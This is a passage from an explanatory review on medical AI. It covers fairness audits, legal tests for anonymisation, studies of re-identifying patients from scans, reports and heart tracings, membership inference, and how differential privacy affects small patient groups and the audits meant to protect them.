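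These results are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues, whose models rated Black patients as *more* urgent. Jarrett and colleagues were looking for changes that moved a deteriorating patient down the queue. Their experiment also shows how a model could pass a test that changes only race and still harm one racial group. If Black patients use emergency departments more because they have less access to other care, as in Obermeyer and colleagues' data, more of them will have the "frequent visitor" label, which stays in place when the test changes "Black" to "White".

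Changing the stated race also leaves the rest of a multimodal record unchanged. It does not add tests that the patient never had or alter the signs of race in an X-ray. In Horiuchi and colleagues' image experiment, a case could describe a patient as Asian while the scan came from someone of another race, and a model might respond to either.

Suppose a Black patient's true blood oxygen is 87% but the finger sensor reads 94%. A model rates the patient as low risk, and the rating stays the same when an auditor changes the stated race to White. The model passes the auditor's test, but both ratings are wrong. A White patient with the same true oxygen level might have had a reading of 89% and been rated as higher risk. To detect this problem, the auditor would have to compare real Black and White patients whose arterial blood tests show the same oxygen level.

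## Whether anonymised multimodal records can be traced back to patients

Auditors need records of real patients, such as finger-sensor readings with matching blood tests, to check whether a model treats two groups equally. Hospitals usually de-identify such records before releasing them. But an X-ray, a heart tracing or a doctor's description may still be distinctive enough for an outsider to identify the patient. The risk depends on what other data the outsider has and how many other people the record could belong to.

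### Legal tests in the US and Europe

Under US health privacy law, one of the two ways hospitals can de-identify records is to remove 18 listed kinds of identifier, according to guidance from HHS, the US health department. These include dates more precise than a year and locations smaller than a state, though hospitals can usually keep the first three digits of a postcode. The hospital must also not know of any way the remaining information could identify a patient.

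The other method is to have a statistical expert judge and document that the risk of a recipient identifying anyone is "very small". HHS sets no numerical limit. Some experts approve a dataset only for a fixed period, because technology and the availability of other data change. Once records meet either standard, the privacy rule no longer restricts their use.

European law has no list of identifiers. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which represents the EU's privacy regulators, published its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* for consultation in July 2026. Under the draft, data are anonymous if nobody who might obtain them could tell one person apart from others by "means reasonably likely to be used". The chance of this must be insignificant, but it does not have to be zero. Whether data are anonymous can also depend on who holds them. For example, the same coded records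 could be personal data for a hospital that has the key to the codes and anonymous for a research institute that cannot get it.

The draft sets out three criteria:

- **No record isolation:** no combination of values in the data is unique to one person.
- **No linkage:** nobody can match a record to other data about the same person.
- **No inference:** nobody can use the data to learn something about a particular person that depends on that person's own record. Learning that smokers in general get more lung cancer does not count.

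Data that meet all three criteria are anonymous, while data that fail any of them need further analysis. LexBlog's *EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) describes all three as mandatory, which is too strict. The difference matters for medical images because almost every X-ray is unique and would fail the first criterion.

| Data | US list of identifiers | European draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pixels | Hospitals remove full-face photographs and "comparable images". The guidance does not mention X-rays or brain scans. | Images are part of a patient's record, so the criteria apply to them. |
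| Signals | Hospitals remove biometric identifiers such as finger and voice prints. The guidance does not mention heart tracings. | Any physical characteristic can help identify a person. |
| Free text | Hospitals remove listed identifiers wherever they recognise them, and any other detail they know would identify the patient. | The criteria apply to text as they do to other data. |

HHS gives the example of a free-text note that mentions the patient is executive vice president of the state university. The hospital has to remove this detail, but it may keep "Newark, NJ" if nobody can tell whether that is the patient's address or the site of a car accident. An expert would have to consider images, signals and text, but the guidance leaves the choice of method to the expert.

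The two legal systems could reach opposite conclusions about the same chest X-rays. A US hospital can release them under the list even if it knows of studies that matched such images to patients, because HHS does not treat awareness of these studies as knowledge that a recipient would use their methods. Under the European draft, a dataset is anonymous only if the risk is insignificant for every person in it. A dataset can therefore fail if a method identifies even one patient, provided the outsider can tell which match is right.

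### What an outsider needs

Suppose a public dataset includes the chest X-ray of the 62-year-old woman from the first section. An outsider could learn four things about her, and would need different information to learn each one.

| Risk | What the outsider learns | What the outsider must already have |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linkage | Two records are both hers | Another record of hers, such as an X-ray from a second clinic |
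| Re-identification | Her name | Another record of hers with her name on it |
| Attribute inference | A missing detail, such as her race | Records of other people that include this detail |
| Membership inference | Whether developers trained a model on her X-ray | The X-ray itself and access to the model |

The first three definitions follow *Quantifying Privacy Risks in Foundation Model Representations of Brain MRI* (Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues, 2026). Attribute inference does not require the outsider to know who the patient is. Networks can predict sex and race from X-rays, so deleting those fields from a dataset may not hide them.

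The hardest part of tracing an anonymised record back to a patient is finding a source that links names to details in the record. Dates of birth and postcodes are risky because public records, such as US voter lists, contain them alongside names. According to estimates that HHS cites, the combination of full date of birth, sex and five-digit postcode is unique for over half of US residents. The combination of year of birth, sex and the first three digits of the postcode is unique for only about 0.04%. Blood results and scans can be as distinctive as a date of birth, but few people outside healthcare have named copies to compare them with, although a clinic's staff or someone who stole its files could.

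### Matching scans and heart tracings

If an outsider has another scan of the same patient, software can often match the two. Paul, Shovo and Sidibé (2026), in *LAPIS*, trained networks to predict whether two X-rays from the NIH collection show the same person. For X-rays from different examinations, the best network scored a random pair from one patient as more similar than a random pair from two patients 97.4% of the time (AUC 0.974).

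Brain scans may be even more distinctive. Bajar and colleagues tested five networks that turn a scan into a list of features, which hospitals might share instead of the scan. For each scan, they looked for the other scan with the most similar features. With the most revealing network for each dataset, the closest match came from the same person up to 99% of the time among 69 people and over 90% among 150. None of the networks had been trained to identify people. The test was fairly easy, though, because every search included at least one other scan of the same person, and searches in the smaller dataset included more than six on average.

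Removing the face from a head scan does not prevent the scan from being matched. Bajar and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which software still matched 66% to 73% of scans after the face was removed. Sharma, Pölönen and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Linkage of Brain MRI using Image Similarity Measures*, removed everything except the brain and still matched scans almost perfectly. Their largest test covered 227 people in an Alzheimer's study, most of them scanned one to three years apart under different protocols. They used standard free software and did not need to train a neural network. Under the European test, this makes it harder to argue that the method is too costly for an outsider to use.

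The evidence for electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) is weaker. *Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing* (Wang, Khatibi and colleagues, 2025) reports 85% accuracy among 109 people, although the five datasets it lists contain only 106. The network had to identify known people and reject unknown ones. It wrongly rejected 12.8% of known people and linked 15.6% of unknown people to a known person.

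The researchers cut the tracings into segments of a few seconds, and many of the training and test segments seem to have come from the same recording. Matching such segments is much easier than matching tracings taken years apart. The datasets also came from different devices and groups of patients, so the network could have narrowed down a person's identity by recognising which dataset a segment came from.

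### From a small pool to a national one

These results do not show that an outsider could find a patient in a national database. An AUC of 0.974 means that, on average, 2.6% of other people's X-rays will look more like a patient's X-ray than the patient's own second X-ray does. That is about three people in a pool of 100, and 260,000 in a pool of 10 million. Some patients with unusual anatomy might still be the top match in the larger pool, but most would not.

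False matches cause a similar problem for heart tracings. Suppose an outsider has tracings from 100 named people and searches two collections for those people, with the error rates Wang and colleagues found.

| | Small collection | National collection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Named people present | 100 | 100 |
| Strangers present | 100 | 10 million |
| Named people recognised | 87 | 87 |
| Strangers wrongly linked to a name | 16 | 1,560,000 |
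| Share of links that are right | 85% | About 1 in 18,000 |

The outsider could require a closer match, which would reduce the false links but miss more of the named people. Even if the software still recognised all 87 of them, half of the links would be right only if it wrongly linked no more than about one stranger in 115,000. A study of 109 people is too small to show that a method is that accurate.

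An outsider who knows a patient's sex, age and hospital can also narrow the pool, perhaps to a few hundred records, and the published results are much more relevant to a pool of that size. The success rate of a matching method is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of the pool and how an outsider could narrow it.

### Is a scan a photograph of the patient?

Few outsiders have a named scan of a patient to compare with an anonymised one, but named photographs are easy to find online. Patients would therefore be much easier to identify if software could turn any scan into a recognisable face. *MirrorNet* (Simkó, 2026) reports doing this with CT scans of the pelvis and concludes that a de-identified scan is "in effect, a photograph of the patient".

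Simkó had pelvic scans from 180 patients but no photographs of them, so the experiment paired each scan with a photograph of an unrelated man from a public collection. A network learned to produce the paired photograph from the scan. On patients it had not seen in training, it reportedly recovered hair, build, apparent age and skin tone. Because the photographs were not of the patients, the experiment does not show that scans can be traced back to them.

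The scans and photographs show different people, so a scan of a patient's pelvis could not reveal whether the stranger in the paired photograph is bald. If the faces the network produced resembled the paired photographs, the likely reason is that they looked like an average man, or that the pairing followed some pattern the paper does not describe. Simkó suggests that the network missed beards and facial expressions because the scan and the photograph date from different times, but the mismatch between people could also explain this.

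The average error in the generated faces was 0.163 on a scale from 0 to 1. Simkó does not report the error for guessing an average face, or test whether anyone could pick the right photograph from a line-up. Simkó also points out that a photograph converted to a scan and back looks much the same, but the networks were trained to do this and could learn it regardless of which face belonged to which scan. A convincing test would use real photographs of consenting patients and measure how often the generated face was closest to the right patient's photograph.

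Head scans carry a different risk from other scans because they can include the face. Bajar and colleagues cite Boutet and colleagues, who matched faces reconstructed from brain scans to public photographs. A chest or pelvic scan can be distinctive, but like a fingerprint, it reveals a name only to someone who has a named record from the same patient to match it against.

### Tracing clinical reports

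Clinical text seems harder to link, at least in one test. In *The Text Beside the Image*, Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026) used software to find names in German cardiology letters and replace them with invented ones. They then tried to use the words around each replaced name to identify which of 207 people the passage was about. An untrained method never ranked the right person first, and a trained one did so for only 0.71% of 138 queries (one query), about as often as guessing would.

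This is weak evidence that the replacement protected anyone, because the method had a success rate of only 2.73% even on the original letters. More than half of the people appeared in only one letter, and heart patients' letters tend to use similar words. The researchers also had to insert artificial names, because the letters were already de-identified.

The same study's e-mail results are more informative. The right person ranked first for 72% of queries on the original text, and for 0.9% (untrained) or 3.9% (trained) after replacement. That is a large reduction, but 3.9% is still about 146 times the rate expected from guessing among 3,697 people.

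Replacing names also leaves other details in place. In the cardiology letters, the software missed only one of 2,800 mentions of a person, but 13% of patients still had an identifier of some type in their letters. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (Huang, Haffari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a redacted text that still describes a 37-year-old female nephrologist in Brisbane. It proposes measuring risk by how many people a text could still be about. The method produces a list of candidates that includes the right person with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A list of three means much more risk than a list of a million. The probability is guaranteed only for the kind of outsider tested, and only if the right person is in the pool from which the list is drawn.

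### Matching an X-ray to its report

Multimodal records carry an additional risk because one part of a record can be used to find another. If a hospital publishes its X-rays but restricts access to the reports, an outsider who has obtained some of those reports elsewhere might be able to use a vision-language model to match them to the X-rays.

Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Linkage Precision for Released Medical Vision-Language Models*, tested eight public models on three datasets. When the models had to pick the right report for every X-ray from all the reports, they succeeded at most 0.40% of the time. An outsider does not have to match every X-ray, so the researchers also looked at the 100 X-rays for which the best-matching report was furthest ahead of the second best. The table gives results for the most successful model, MedSigLIP, on X-rays from 70 institutions.

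| Information used | Correct among the 100 chosen X-rays |
| --- | --- |
| Model alone, 24,587 sets of reports | 2% |
| Sex, five-year age band and X-ray view, without the model | 25% |
| Model with sex, age band and view | 68% |
| The same, with five times as many reports | 37% |
| Model with sex, age band, view and year | 99% |

Sex, age band and view reduced the typical number of possible reports from 24,587 to 327, and adding the year reduced it to 24. With so few left, guessing alone would have been right for about 20% of the chosen X-rays in the last row. In the fourth row, a larger pool again made linkage harder.

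A success rate averaged over all patients would hide most of this risk. Even with sex, age band and view, the model matched only 6% of all X-rays correctly. But the outsider could pick out a small set of matches that were mostly correct, which is the situation the European draft addresses.

The outsider in this test had a lot of help, because the reports came with accurate details of age and sex and the right report was always in the collection. When 5% of the entries for each detail were wrong, the success rate fell from 68% to 41%. When the right report was missing for a quarter of the X-rays, it fell to 56%, and the model's confidence could not be used to tell which reports were missing. The study did not try to recover names, so it measured linkage, not re-identification.

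General-purpose models did much worse. When sex, age band and view were known, two versions of CLIP were right on 2% and 4% of their 1,000 most confident matches, compared with 29% for MedSigLIP. Models that perform better on X-rays are therefore likely to be better at linking them too. Hospitals could run this kind of test before releasing data to decide which details to publish, but fairness audits need some of those details, including sex and age.

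### Altering X-rays before release

A hospital could change the images instead of withholding details. LAPIS separates an X-ray's internal features into a part that mainly distinguishes patients and a part that mainly shows disease. It replaces the first part with a blend from two other patients and turns the result back into an image. Paul and colleagues compared it with PriCheXy-Net, an earlier method that slightly warps the image.

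| Images | AUC for linking two examinations of one patient | Original image found by simple comparison | Diagnostic AUROC after training on the images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.974 | 100% | 0.812 |
| Passed through the network without replacement | 0.961 | 94.3% | 0.798 |
| PriCheXy-Net | 0.826 | 22.4% | 0.768 |
| LAPIS | 0.791 | 34.7% | 0.786 |

LAPIS made two examinations harder to link than PriCheXy-Net did, but PriCheXy-Net was better at hiding which original an altered image came from. Neither lowered the AUC to about 0.5, the level needed to make patients untraceable. Some of the remaining signal came from how staff took the X-rays. When the researchers compared only images taken in similar ways, the AUC for LAPIS fell to 0.742.

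The altered images were also less useful for diagnosis. Paul and colleagues report a loss of 0.012 in AUROC, within the limit of 0.02 they had set in advance, but their baseline was images that had already passed through the network. Compared with the original X-rays, the loss was 0.026. The method particularly impaired detection of emphysema, a lung disease that appears as a subtle change in texture, with the replacement step alone causing a further loss of 0.034.

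The comparison also shows why hospitals should test such methods against outsiders who know how the methods work. PriCheXy-Net's developers reported an AUC of 0.577, close to guessing. Paul and colleagues attribute their higher figure to testing a different task, linking two examinations instead of finding the original image. But they also got 0.784 for finding the original, so the change of task can't fully explain the gap. Their networks had trained on altered images, which probably made a large difference.

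### Which patients are most exposed

Linkage requires a second record from the same patient, so patients with many scans are more exposed than those with one. Patients with many scans also tend to be sicker. In the NIH collection, about 43% of patients had repeated examinations, and 50.0% of their X-rays showed an abnormality, compared with 26.7% for patients examined once.

Patients with an unusual combination of details are also easier to trace. In the image-to-report study, an outsider who used only sex, age band and view did best by choosing the X-rays that could match the fewest reports. If a dataset contains 300 women aged 60 to 64 and four aged 90 or over, a random guess within the age band would be right one time in 300 for the younger women and one time in four for the older women.

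Membership inference is another way to expose patients, in which an outsider guesses whether a record was in a model's training data. This is possible because models often fit the records they trained on a little better than new ones. If developers trained the model only on people with HIV, learning that a patient's record was included would reveal their diagnosis. For a general X-ray model, it might reveal little more than that the patient once visited a certain hospital.

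Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, tested whether patients are more exposed when a model can easily recognise their race, sex or age. Using CheXpert and the NIH X-rays, they took features from frozen image networks and trained 200 small disease models on them, each on a random half of the patients. For each patient, they compared the 100 models trained on that patient's X-rays with the 100 that were not.

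How easily the features revealed a patient's group was almost unrelated to how exposed that patient was. All 72 associations in CheXpert were small enough to count as zero under the study's limit. In the NIH data, six associations for age fell outside the limit, but in those cases, patients whose age was easier to recognise were less exposed. Removing demographic information that a linear formula could detect narrowed age gaps in underdiagnosis but left exposure unchanged. Developers therefore cannot assume that fixing either bias or privacy will also fix the other.

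The design of the disease model had a much larger effect. The table compares two designs that used the same image network on CheXpert. A patient counts as highly exposed if the test had an AUC of at least 0.9 for detecting whether a model was trained on that patient's data.

| Disease model | Diagnostic AUROC | AUC for detecting membership | Highly exposed patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 0.772 | 0.694 | 1.4% |
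| One extra layer | 0.766 | 0.907 | 59.6% |

The extra layer greatly increased exposure without improving diagnosis. These figures may be unusually high because the image network had been trained on CheXpert, but the NIH data showed the same pattern. The test also assumed a stronger attacker than most real ones, since an outsider rarely has 200 models and a list of whose records were used to train each one.

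Pool size also affects how likely a flagged record is to be in the training data. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 0.1% of the records a model was not trained on, the test detected 12.4% of the records it was trained on. At these rates, if half of the tested records are in the training data, so are 99% of the flagged records. If an outsider tests a million people's records and only 5,000 are in the training data, the test flags 620 of those 5,000 and 995 of the others, so only 38% of the flagged records are in the training data.

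These results do not show that all racial and age groups are equally exposed. A model might recognise Black and White patients equally easily and still expose a larger share of the Black patients because there are fewer of them in the data. Askari and Golnari found that atypical patients, whose images have few close matches in the dataset, were more exposed. Such patients could well be more common in small groups. Askari and Golnari also cite a larger audit by Knolle and colleagues, in which the risk was concentrated in a minority of patients. Some groups were over-represented among those patients, partly because of the groups' size.

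Attribute inference can also expose some groups more than others. An outsider who knows most of a patient's details may be able to infer a missing one from a model's predictions. Suppose a model predicts whether a hospital stay will be long, and depression greatly lengthens the stays of uninsured patients but hardly affects those of insured patients. The model's predictions would then reveal more about depression in uninsured patients than in insured ones.

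Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025), in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, found this pattern in US census data. They tried to infer people's marital status from a model that predicts income. When they strengthened the link between marital status and income among women and weakened it among men, their success rate rose for women and fell for men. An outsider could also use the model's confidence to estimate which groups were easiest to target, so a low average success rate would not protect people in those groups. In hospital records from Texas, inference was also easier when the missing detail was more strongly linked to the outcome. All the data were tabular, so the study does not show how large the differences would be in a model that also uses images or notes.

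## How privacy protection affects small groups and the audits meant to help them

Patients with unusual records are often the easiest to trace, so they benefit most from privacy protection, but it may also harm them the most. The strongest way to protect training data limits what a model can learn from any one patient, and this affects rare groups more because the model has few patients to learn from. Privacy rules also restrict the records of race and disease that auditors need to check whether a group has been harmed.

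### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can change the result of a computation. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one record, and let M be a procedure with some randomness in it, such as training a model. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

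A smaller ε means stronger protection. The other term, δ, is a small allowance for breaking the limit, usually about one divided by the number of records.

Suppose an outsider uses a test to decide whether a woman's X-ray was in the training data, and the test wrongly says yes for 1% of models trained without it. If ε is 1, the test can say yes for at most about 2.7% of models trained with her X-ray, so it is nearly useless. If ε is 8, e^ε is 2,981, and the formula no longer rules out a test that says yes for every model trained with it. Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) interpret ε = 8 more reassuringly in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*. By their interpretation, an outsider who can only narrow the candidates to 18 or more equally likely people has no better than an even chance of picking the one whose record was used.

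### Clipping and noise

Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine*, reviewed 74 medical studies and found that most researchers who protect the training process use a method called DP-SGD. It changes ordinary training, in which each patient's data produce a gradient that indicates how to adjust the model. At every step, the software does the following:

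1. It calculates a separate gradient g for each patient in a small batch.
2. It clips long gradients to a maximum length C, by multiplying g by min(1, C / length of g).
3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise in proportion to C, and uses the result to adjust the model.

Clipping limits how much one patient can contribute, and the noise hides the contribution that remains. Each training step uses up some of the privacy budget ε, so developers can't make up for the noise by training indefinitely.

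Clipping and noise can both hurt a rare group. Suppose a batch contains 250 patients with typical-looking disease and three with unusual-looking disease. The model already handles typical patients fairly well, so their gradients have a length of 2, compared with 12 for the unusual patients. With the clipping threshold C set to 1, clipping halves the typical gradients but cuts the unusual ones to a twelfth. If all the gradients in each group point the same way, the typical patients contribute 250 to the sum and the unusual patients 3. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.8 hardly affects the typical patients' contribution, but it is more than a quarter of the unusual patients' contribution.

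Developers normally help a rare group by repeating its examples or giving them more weight. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, point out that neither method can simply be added to DP-SGD, because the privacy guarantee assumes that each record's influence stays within a fixed limit.

### Early evidence of unequal harm

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a network to recognise handwritten digits after removing all but 500 of the 5,851 examples of the digit 8. With ordinary training, the network reached 97% accuracy on 8s and 99% on 2s. Gradient clipping alone reduced accuracy on 8s to 93%. With clipping and noise (ε = 6.23), accuracy on 8s fell to 77%, while accuracy on 2s was still 98%.

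The same pattern appeared in photographs of faces, where private training reduced accuracy more for 500 darker-skinned faces than for 29,500 lighter-skinned ones. Rarity did not fully explain the pattern. The digit 8 was chosen partly because the network often mistook it for other digits. In a test with pictures of animals and plants, the private model did well on reptiles even though they were relatively rare in the data.

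Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues (2020) tested private training on medical data in *Chasing Your Long Tails*. The strictest privacy setting lowered AUROC from 0.82 to 0.60 for predicting deaths in intensive care (MIMIC-III) and from 0.84 to 0.49 for detecting disease in the NIH X-rays. The usual fairness measures barely changed, probably because the models now performed poorly for everyone.

To look for a subtler harm, the researchers estimated how much each training record helped or hurt predictions for other patients. Without privacy protection, the records that most helped predict deaths among Black patients came from Black patients, but with strong protection they came from White patients. This is weak evidence of harm, because under strong protection the average influence on these predictions was positive for Black patients' records (0.12) and negative for White patients' records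 (−0.40), and influence varied far more within each group than the two averages differed.

### Two large imaging studies

Two studies that first appeared in 2023 found much less harm. In *Private, fair and accurate*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2024) used 193,311 chest X-rays from a hospital in Aachen, Germany, which radiologists had labelled by hand. They started with a network already trained on MIMIC X-rays. AUROC was 0.897 without privacy protection, 0.874 at ε = 7.89 and 0.831 at ε = 0.29.

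The study found similar accuracy for men and women at every level of privacy. Accuracy was slightly lower for patients over 70 than for others, but stronger privacy did not widen that gap. Accuracy was highest for patients under 30, the smallest age group, and their advantage grew as privacy became stricter. The researchers suggest that younger patients' X-rays are clearer and show fewer other illnesses.

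The same study also tested private training on a much smaller set of 1,625 abdominal CT scans, about half from patients with pancreatic cancer. Training at ε = 8 caused no significant loss of AUROC, but at about ε = 1, the model began to perform worse for older patients than for younger ones.

Berrada and colleagues started with a network trained on everyday photographs. With privacy protection at ε = 8, AUROC fell from 0.900 to 0.892 on CheXpert and from 0.811 to 0.795 on MIMIC. They divided MIMIC patients by age, sex, race and combinations of these, and averaged the results of 20 training runs. Each group's AUROC differed from the overall figure by about as much with privacy as without it. Results for small groups varied more, but they were not worse on average.

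This is the best evidence on race, although it covers AUROC rather than error rates at a threshold. Berrada and colleagues say that differential privacy is ready for widespread use, but that a group may need a minimum size to avoid extra harm.

In the Aachen study, the privacy guarantee for X-rays also applies to each image rather than each patient. The 193,311 images came from 45,016 people, an average of about four each. By a standard rule, a guarantee of ε = 1 for one image weakens to roughly ε = 4 for a patient with four images, which raises e^ε from 2.7 to 55. Patients with many scans, who tend to be sicker and easier to link, therefore get the weakest protection.

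The review by Mohammadi and colleagues does not resolve the disagreement. Its summary says that privacy protection reduces performance disproportionately for some demographic groups, but the main text calls the effect "highly context-dependent". The review lists only five of its 74 studies as testing fairness, and only one of those examined race. Three of the five came from Tayebi Arasteh, who also co-wrote the review. In one of these, on speech disorders, private training harmed some age groups more than others.

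### What explains the difference

| Study | Data | ε | Performance without and with privacy | Gaps between groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov | Handwritten digits | 6.23 | 97% and 77% (rare digit), 99% and 98% (common digit) | Much wider |
| Suriyakumar and colleagues | NIH X-rays | 0.84 | AUROC 0.84 and 0.49 | Little change |
| Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues (2024) | Aachen X-rays | 7.89 | AUROC 0.897 and 0.874 | Little change |
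| Berrada and colleagues | MIMIC X-rays | 8 | AUROC 0.811 and 0.795 | Little change |

How much the model still has to learn from the private data seems to matter most. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues, 2026) compares five starting points for the same type of network, trained on 591,884 X-rays from five collections. The next table gives average results at ε = 1 or less, comparing men, women and three age groups.

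| What the network had learned from | Fall in AUROC, all patients | Fall in AUROC, worst-served group | AUROC with privacy, worst-served group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.118 | 0.114 | 0.498 |
| Photographs with labels | 0.178 | 0.177 | 0.613 |
| Photographs without labels | 0.125 | 0.156 | 0.663 |
| MIMIC X-rays | 0.051 | 0.059 | 0.782 |
| MIMIC X-rays, with private training | 0.073 | 0.093 | 0.697 |

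A network already trained to recognize fluid around the lungs needs only small adjustments, which are less affected by clipping and noise. The 2020 failure on the NIH X-rays was therefore probably avoidable. On the same collection, the network first trained on MIMIC reached an AUROC of 0.737 at a similar ε, though for five findings instead of 14. Suriyakumar and colleagues' weakest privacy setting also scored only 0.51. Its ε of about 174,000 guarantees essentially no privacy, so their training method must have been failing for reasons other than a strict guarantee.

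Training the network on MIMIC first helps, but the Boston patients whose X-rays are in that dataset aren't covered by the privacy guarantee, which applies to patients of the hospital that later adapts the network. Protecting the Boston patients too lowered AUROC by about 0.05.

How hard a group's disease is to recognise may also matter more than the group's size. In the 2026 study, the worst-served group was usually people aged 70 or over, who were not rare. In the Aachen collection, for example, more than a quarter of the X-rays came from people aged 77 or over. In their earlier study, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found that privacy protection reduced AUROC most for diagnoses that were already hard to make. The reduction was almost uncorrelated with the number of examples of a diagnosis (a correlation of 0.06).

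These results don't rule out harm to very small groups. The digit 8 made up less than 1% of its training data, and the 2026 study did not examine race. A narrow gap also doesn't prove that a group is safe. *Privacy at a Price* (2024) reports that gaps do not grow steadily as privacy gets stronger, because with enough noise the model's predictions are no better than chance for everyone. In the 2026 study, the network trained from scratch had the smallest age gap (0.036) but performed close to chance in every group.

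The clipping limit also matters, but research has not identified one best setting. *Privacy at a Price* found that gaps appear later when the limit is lower, because the noise is proportional to the limit. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) found that keeping the limit from falling too low improves accuracy for the worst-served class, because clipping then removes less of that class's signal. Both findings can hold, since a lower limit reduces noise but cuts more from long gradients. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) proposes adjusting clipping separately for each group, but this requires a record of who belongs to which group.

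### Do fairness methods expose patients?

Methods that make a model fairer could weaken privacy, for example by making the model fit a small group's records more closely. In *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026) tested this by using membership inference on models trained with five fairness methods, across six real datasets and one artificial one. All were tabular, and only one, a US survey of 15,830 people's health care use, concerned health.

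Smaller groups were more exposed with every fairness method the researchers used. A simplified calculation in the study suggests this is because removing one person from a group of n changes the model's predictions for that group by an amount proportional to 1/n. One person's presence is therefore much easier to detect in a group of 20 than in a group of 2,000.

The fairness methods had no consistent effect on exposure:

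- Enforcing fairness during training reduced exposure most in random forests, which combine many decision trees, but did poorly with single trees and neural networks.
- Giving some records more weight reduced exposure slightly.
- Altering the inputs to make them less revealing of group membership sometimes raised exposure and sometimes lowered it.
- Adding artificial records helped on some datasets but not others.
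- Adjusting predictions after training made membership almost impossible to detect, but changed accuracy unpredictably between groups.

Overall accuracy rarely changed by more than 3 points, but accuracy for a single group changed by up to 33 points. The results fit Askari and Golnari's finding on X-rays that fixing bias doesn't automatically fix privacy, nor does fixing privacy automatically fix bias.

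Adding differential privacy then reduced the success of membership inference to about the level of guessing in most groups. In the health survey, it also made the model much worse at identifying people who used a lot of care. Training a random forest privately lowered accuracy for these people by 33 percentage points if they were White and 25 if they were not, while raising it by 2 to 5 points for people who used little care. In another test on the same survey, the private model identified fewer than 5% of the people who used a lot of care in either racial group.

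In this survey, the larger loss was among White people, whereas Suleymanov and colleagues emphasise harm to under-represented groups. The outcome mattered most. A private model can learn to give nearly everyone the most common answer, which in medicine is usually "healthy". Most fairness measures then improve because the model misses ill people in every group, which is known as levelling down.

### The audit dilemma

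To find out whether private training has harmed a group, an auditor has to measure the model's performance in that group. The conflict with privacy can be set out in five steps:

1. To measure a gap, an auditor must know each patient's group, whether the patient was ill and what the model predicted.
2. These facts are often in different places, such as a registration system, another hospital's records and the developer's software, so someone has to collect and link them.
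3. Linked records of race and disease are sensitive, and people in small groups are the easiest to pick out from them.
4. Privacy rules therefore restrict collecting, linking and publishing such records, and the restrictions affect small groups most.
5. So the gaps that are hardest to measure are in the groups that most need checking.

The fourth step is the easiest to challenge, because it depends on the country and the kind of restriction. The US list of 18 identifiers doesn't include race or sex, so hospitals can keep both in de-identified data, as MIMIC does. A hospital can also examine small numbers internally even if a rule stops it from publishing them. The dilemma is harder to avoid where nobody records ethnicity.

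Small-cell suppression shows how a publication rule can hide a gap. The US Medicare agency, for example, doesn't let researchers who use its data publish counts of 1 to 10 people. Suppose a hospital wants to publish this audit under the same rule:

| Patients | Ill | Missed by the model | Miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| Black | 60 | 15 | 25% |
| Asian | 30 | 9 | 30% |
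| All | 590 | 124 | 21% |

The hospital must remove the 9. Readers could still work it out by subtracting 100 and 15 from 124, so the hospital has to remove another number, most likely the 15. The published table then gives a miss rate only for White patients and for all patients combined. The hospital could combine the other two groups and report 24 missed out of 90, but this would hide any difference between them.

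Suppression also prevents researchers from combining small studies. Ten hospitals with 30 ill Asian patients each would have 300 in total, about the number needed to detect a 10-point gap, according to the earlier calculation. But if the model missed nine of the 30 at each hospital, no hospital could publish its count of missed patients.

### Inferring race

When records don't include race, auditors can estimate it, usually from surnames and addresses. Bhosale and colleagues suggested predicting missing entries from X-rays. The resulting errors tend to make gaps look smaller. Suppose a model misses 30% of disease in Black patients and 20% in White patients. Of the patients the software labels Black, 80% are Black and the rest White. Of those it labels White, 95% are White and the rest Black. The auditor would measure:

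Labelled Black: 0.80 × 30% + 0.20 × 20% = 28%

Labelled White: 0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 30% = 20.5%

The measured gap shrinks from 10 points to 7.5, and the number of ill patients needed per group to detect it rises from about 290 to 510. An auditor who knew these error rates could correct for them only if the software's mistakes were unrelated to the diagnostic model's. If both made errors on the same unusual X-rays, the true gap could be larger or smaller than the corrected estimate.

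Inferring race can help with a first check on a large group, but it is a poor basis for declaring a model fair. It also creates a new sensitive record about people who may have chosen not to give their race.

### Third parties and secure computation

A hospital could instead ask a trusted organisation, such as a disease registry, to hold the demographic data. The hospital would send coded patient numbers with the model's predictions and the diagnoses, and the registry would return only the results for each group. The audit could then use real group labels without revealing them to the model's developer. But the registry would need a way to link the records, and it would hold each patient's race, diagnosis and code together, which would make a security failure there more serious.

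Secure computation lets organisations calculate a joint result without showing each other their data. Suppose three hospitals missed 9, 7 and 8 Asian patients. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one hospital adds to its count and the other subtracts.

| Hospital | Calculation | Number sent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 9 + 50 + 20 | 79 |
| B | 7 − 50 + 35 | −8 |
| C | 8 − 20 − 35 | −47 |
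| Total | | 24 |

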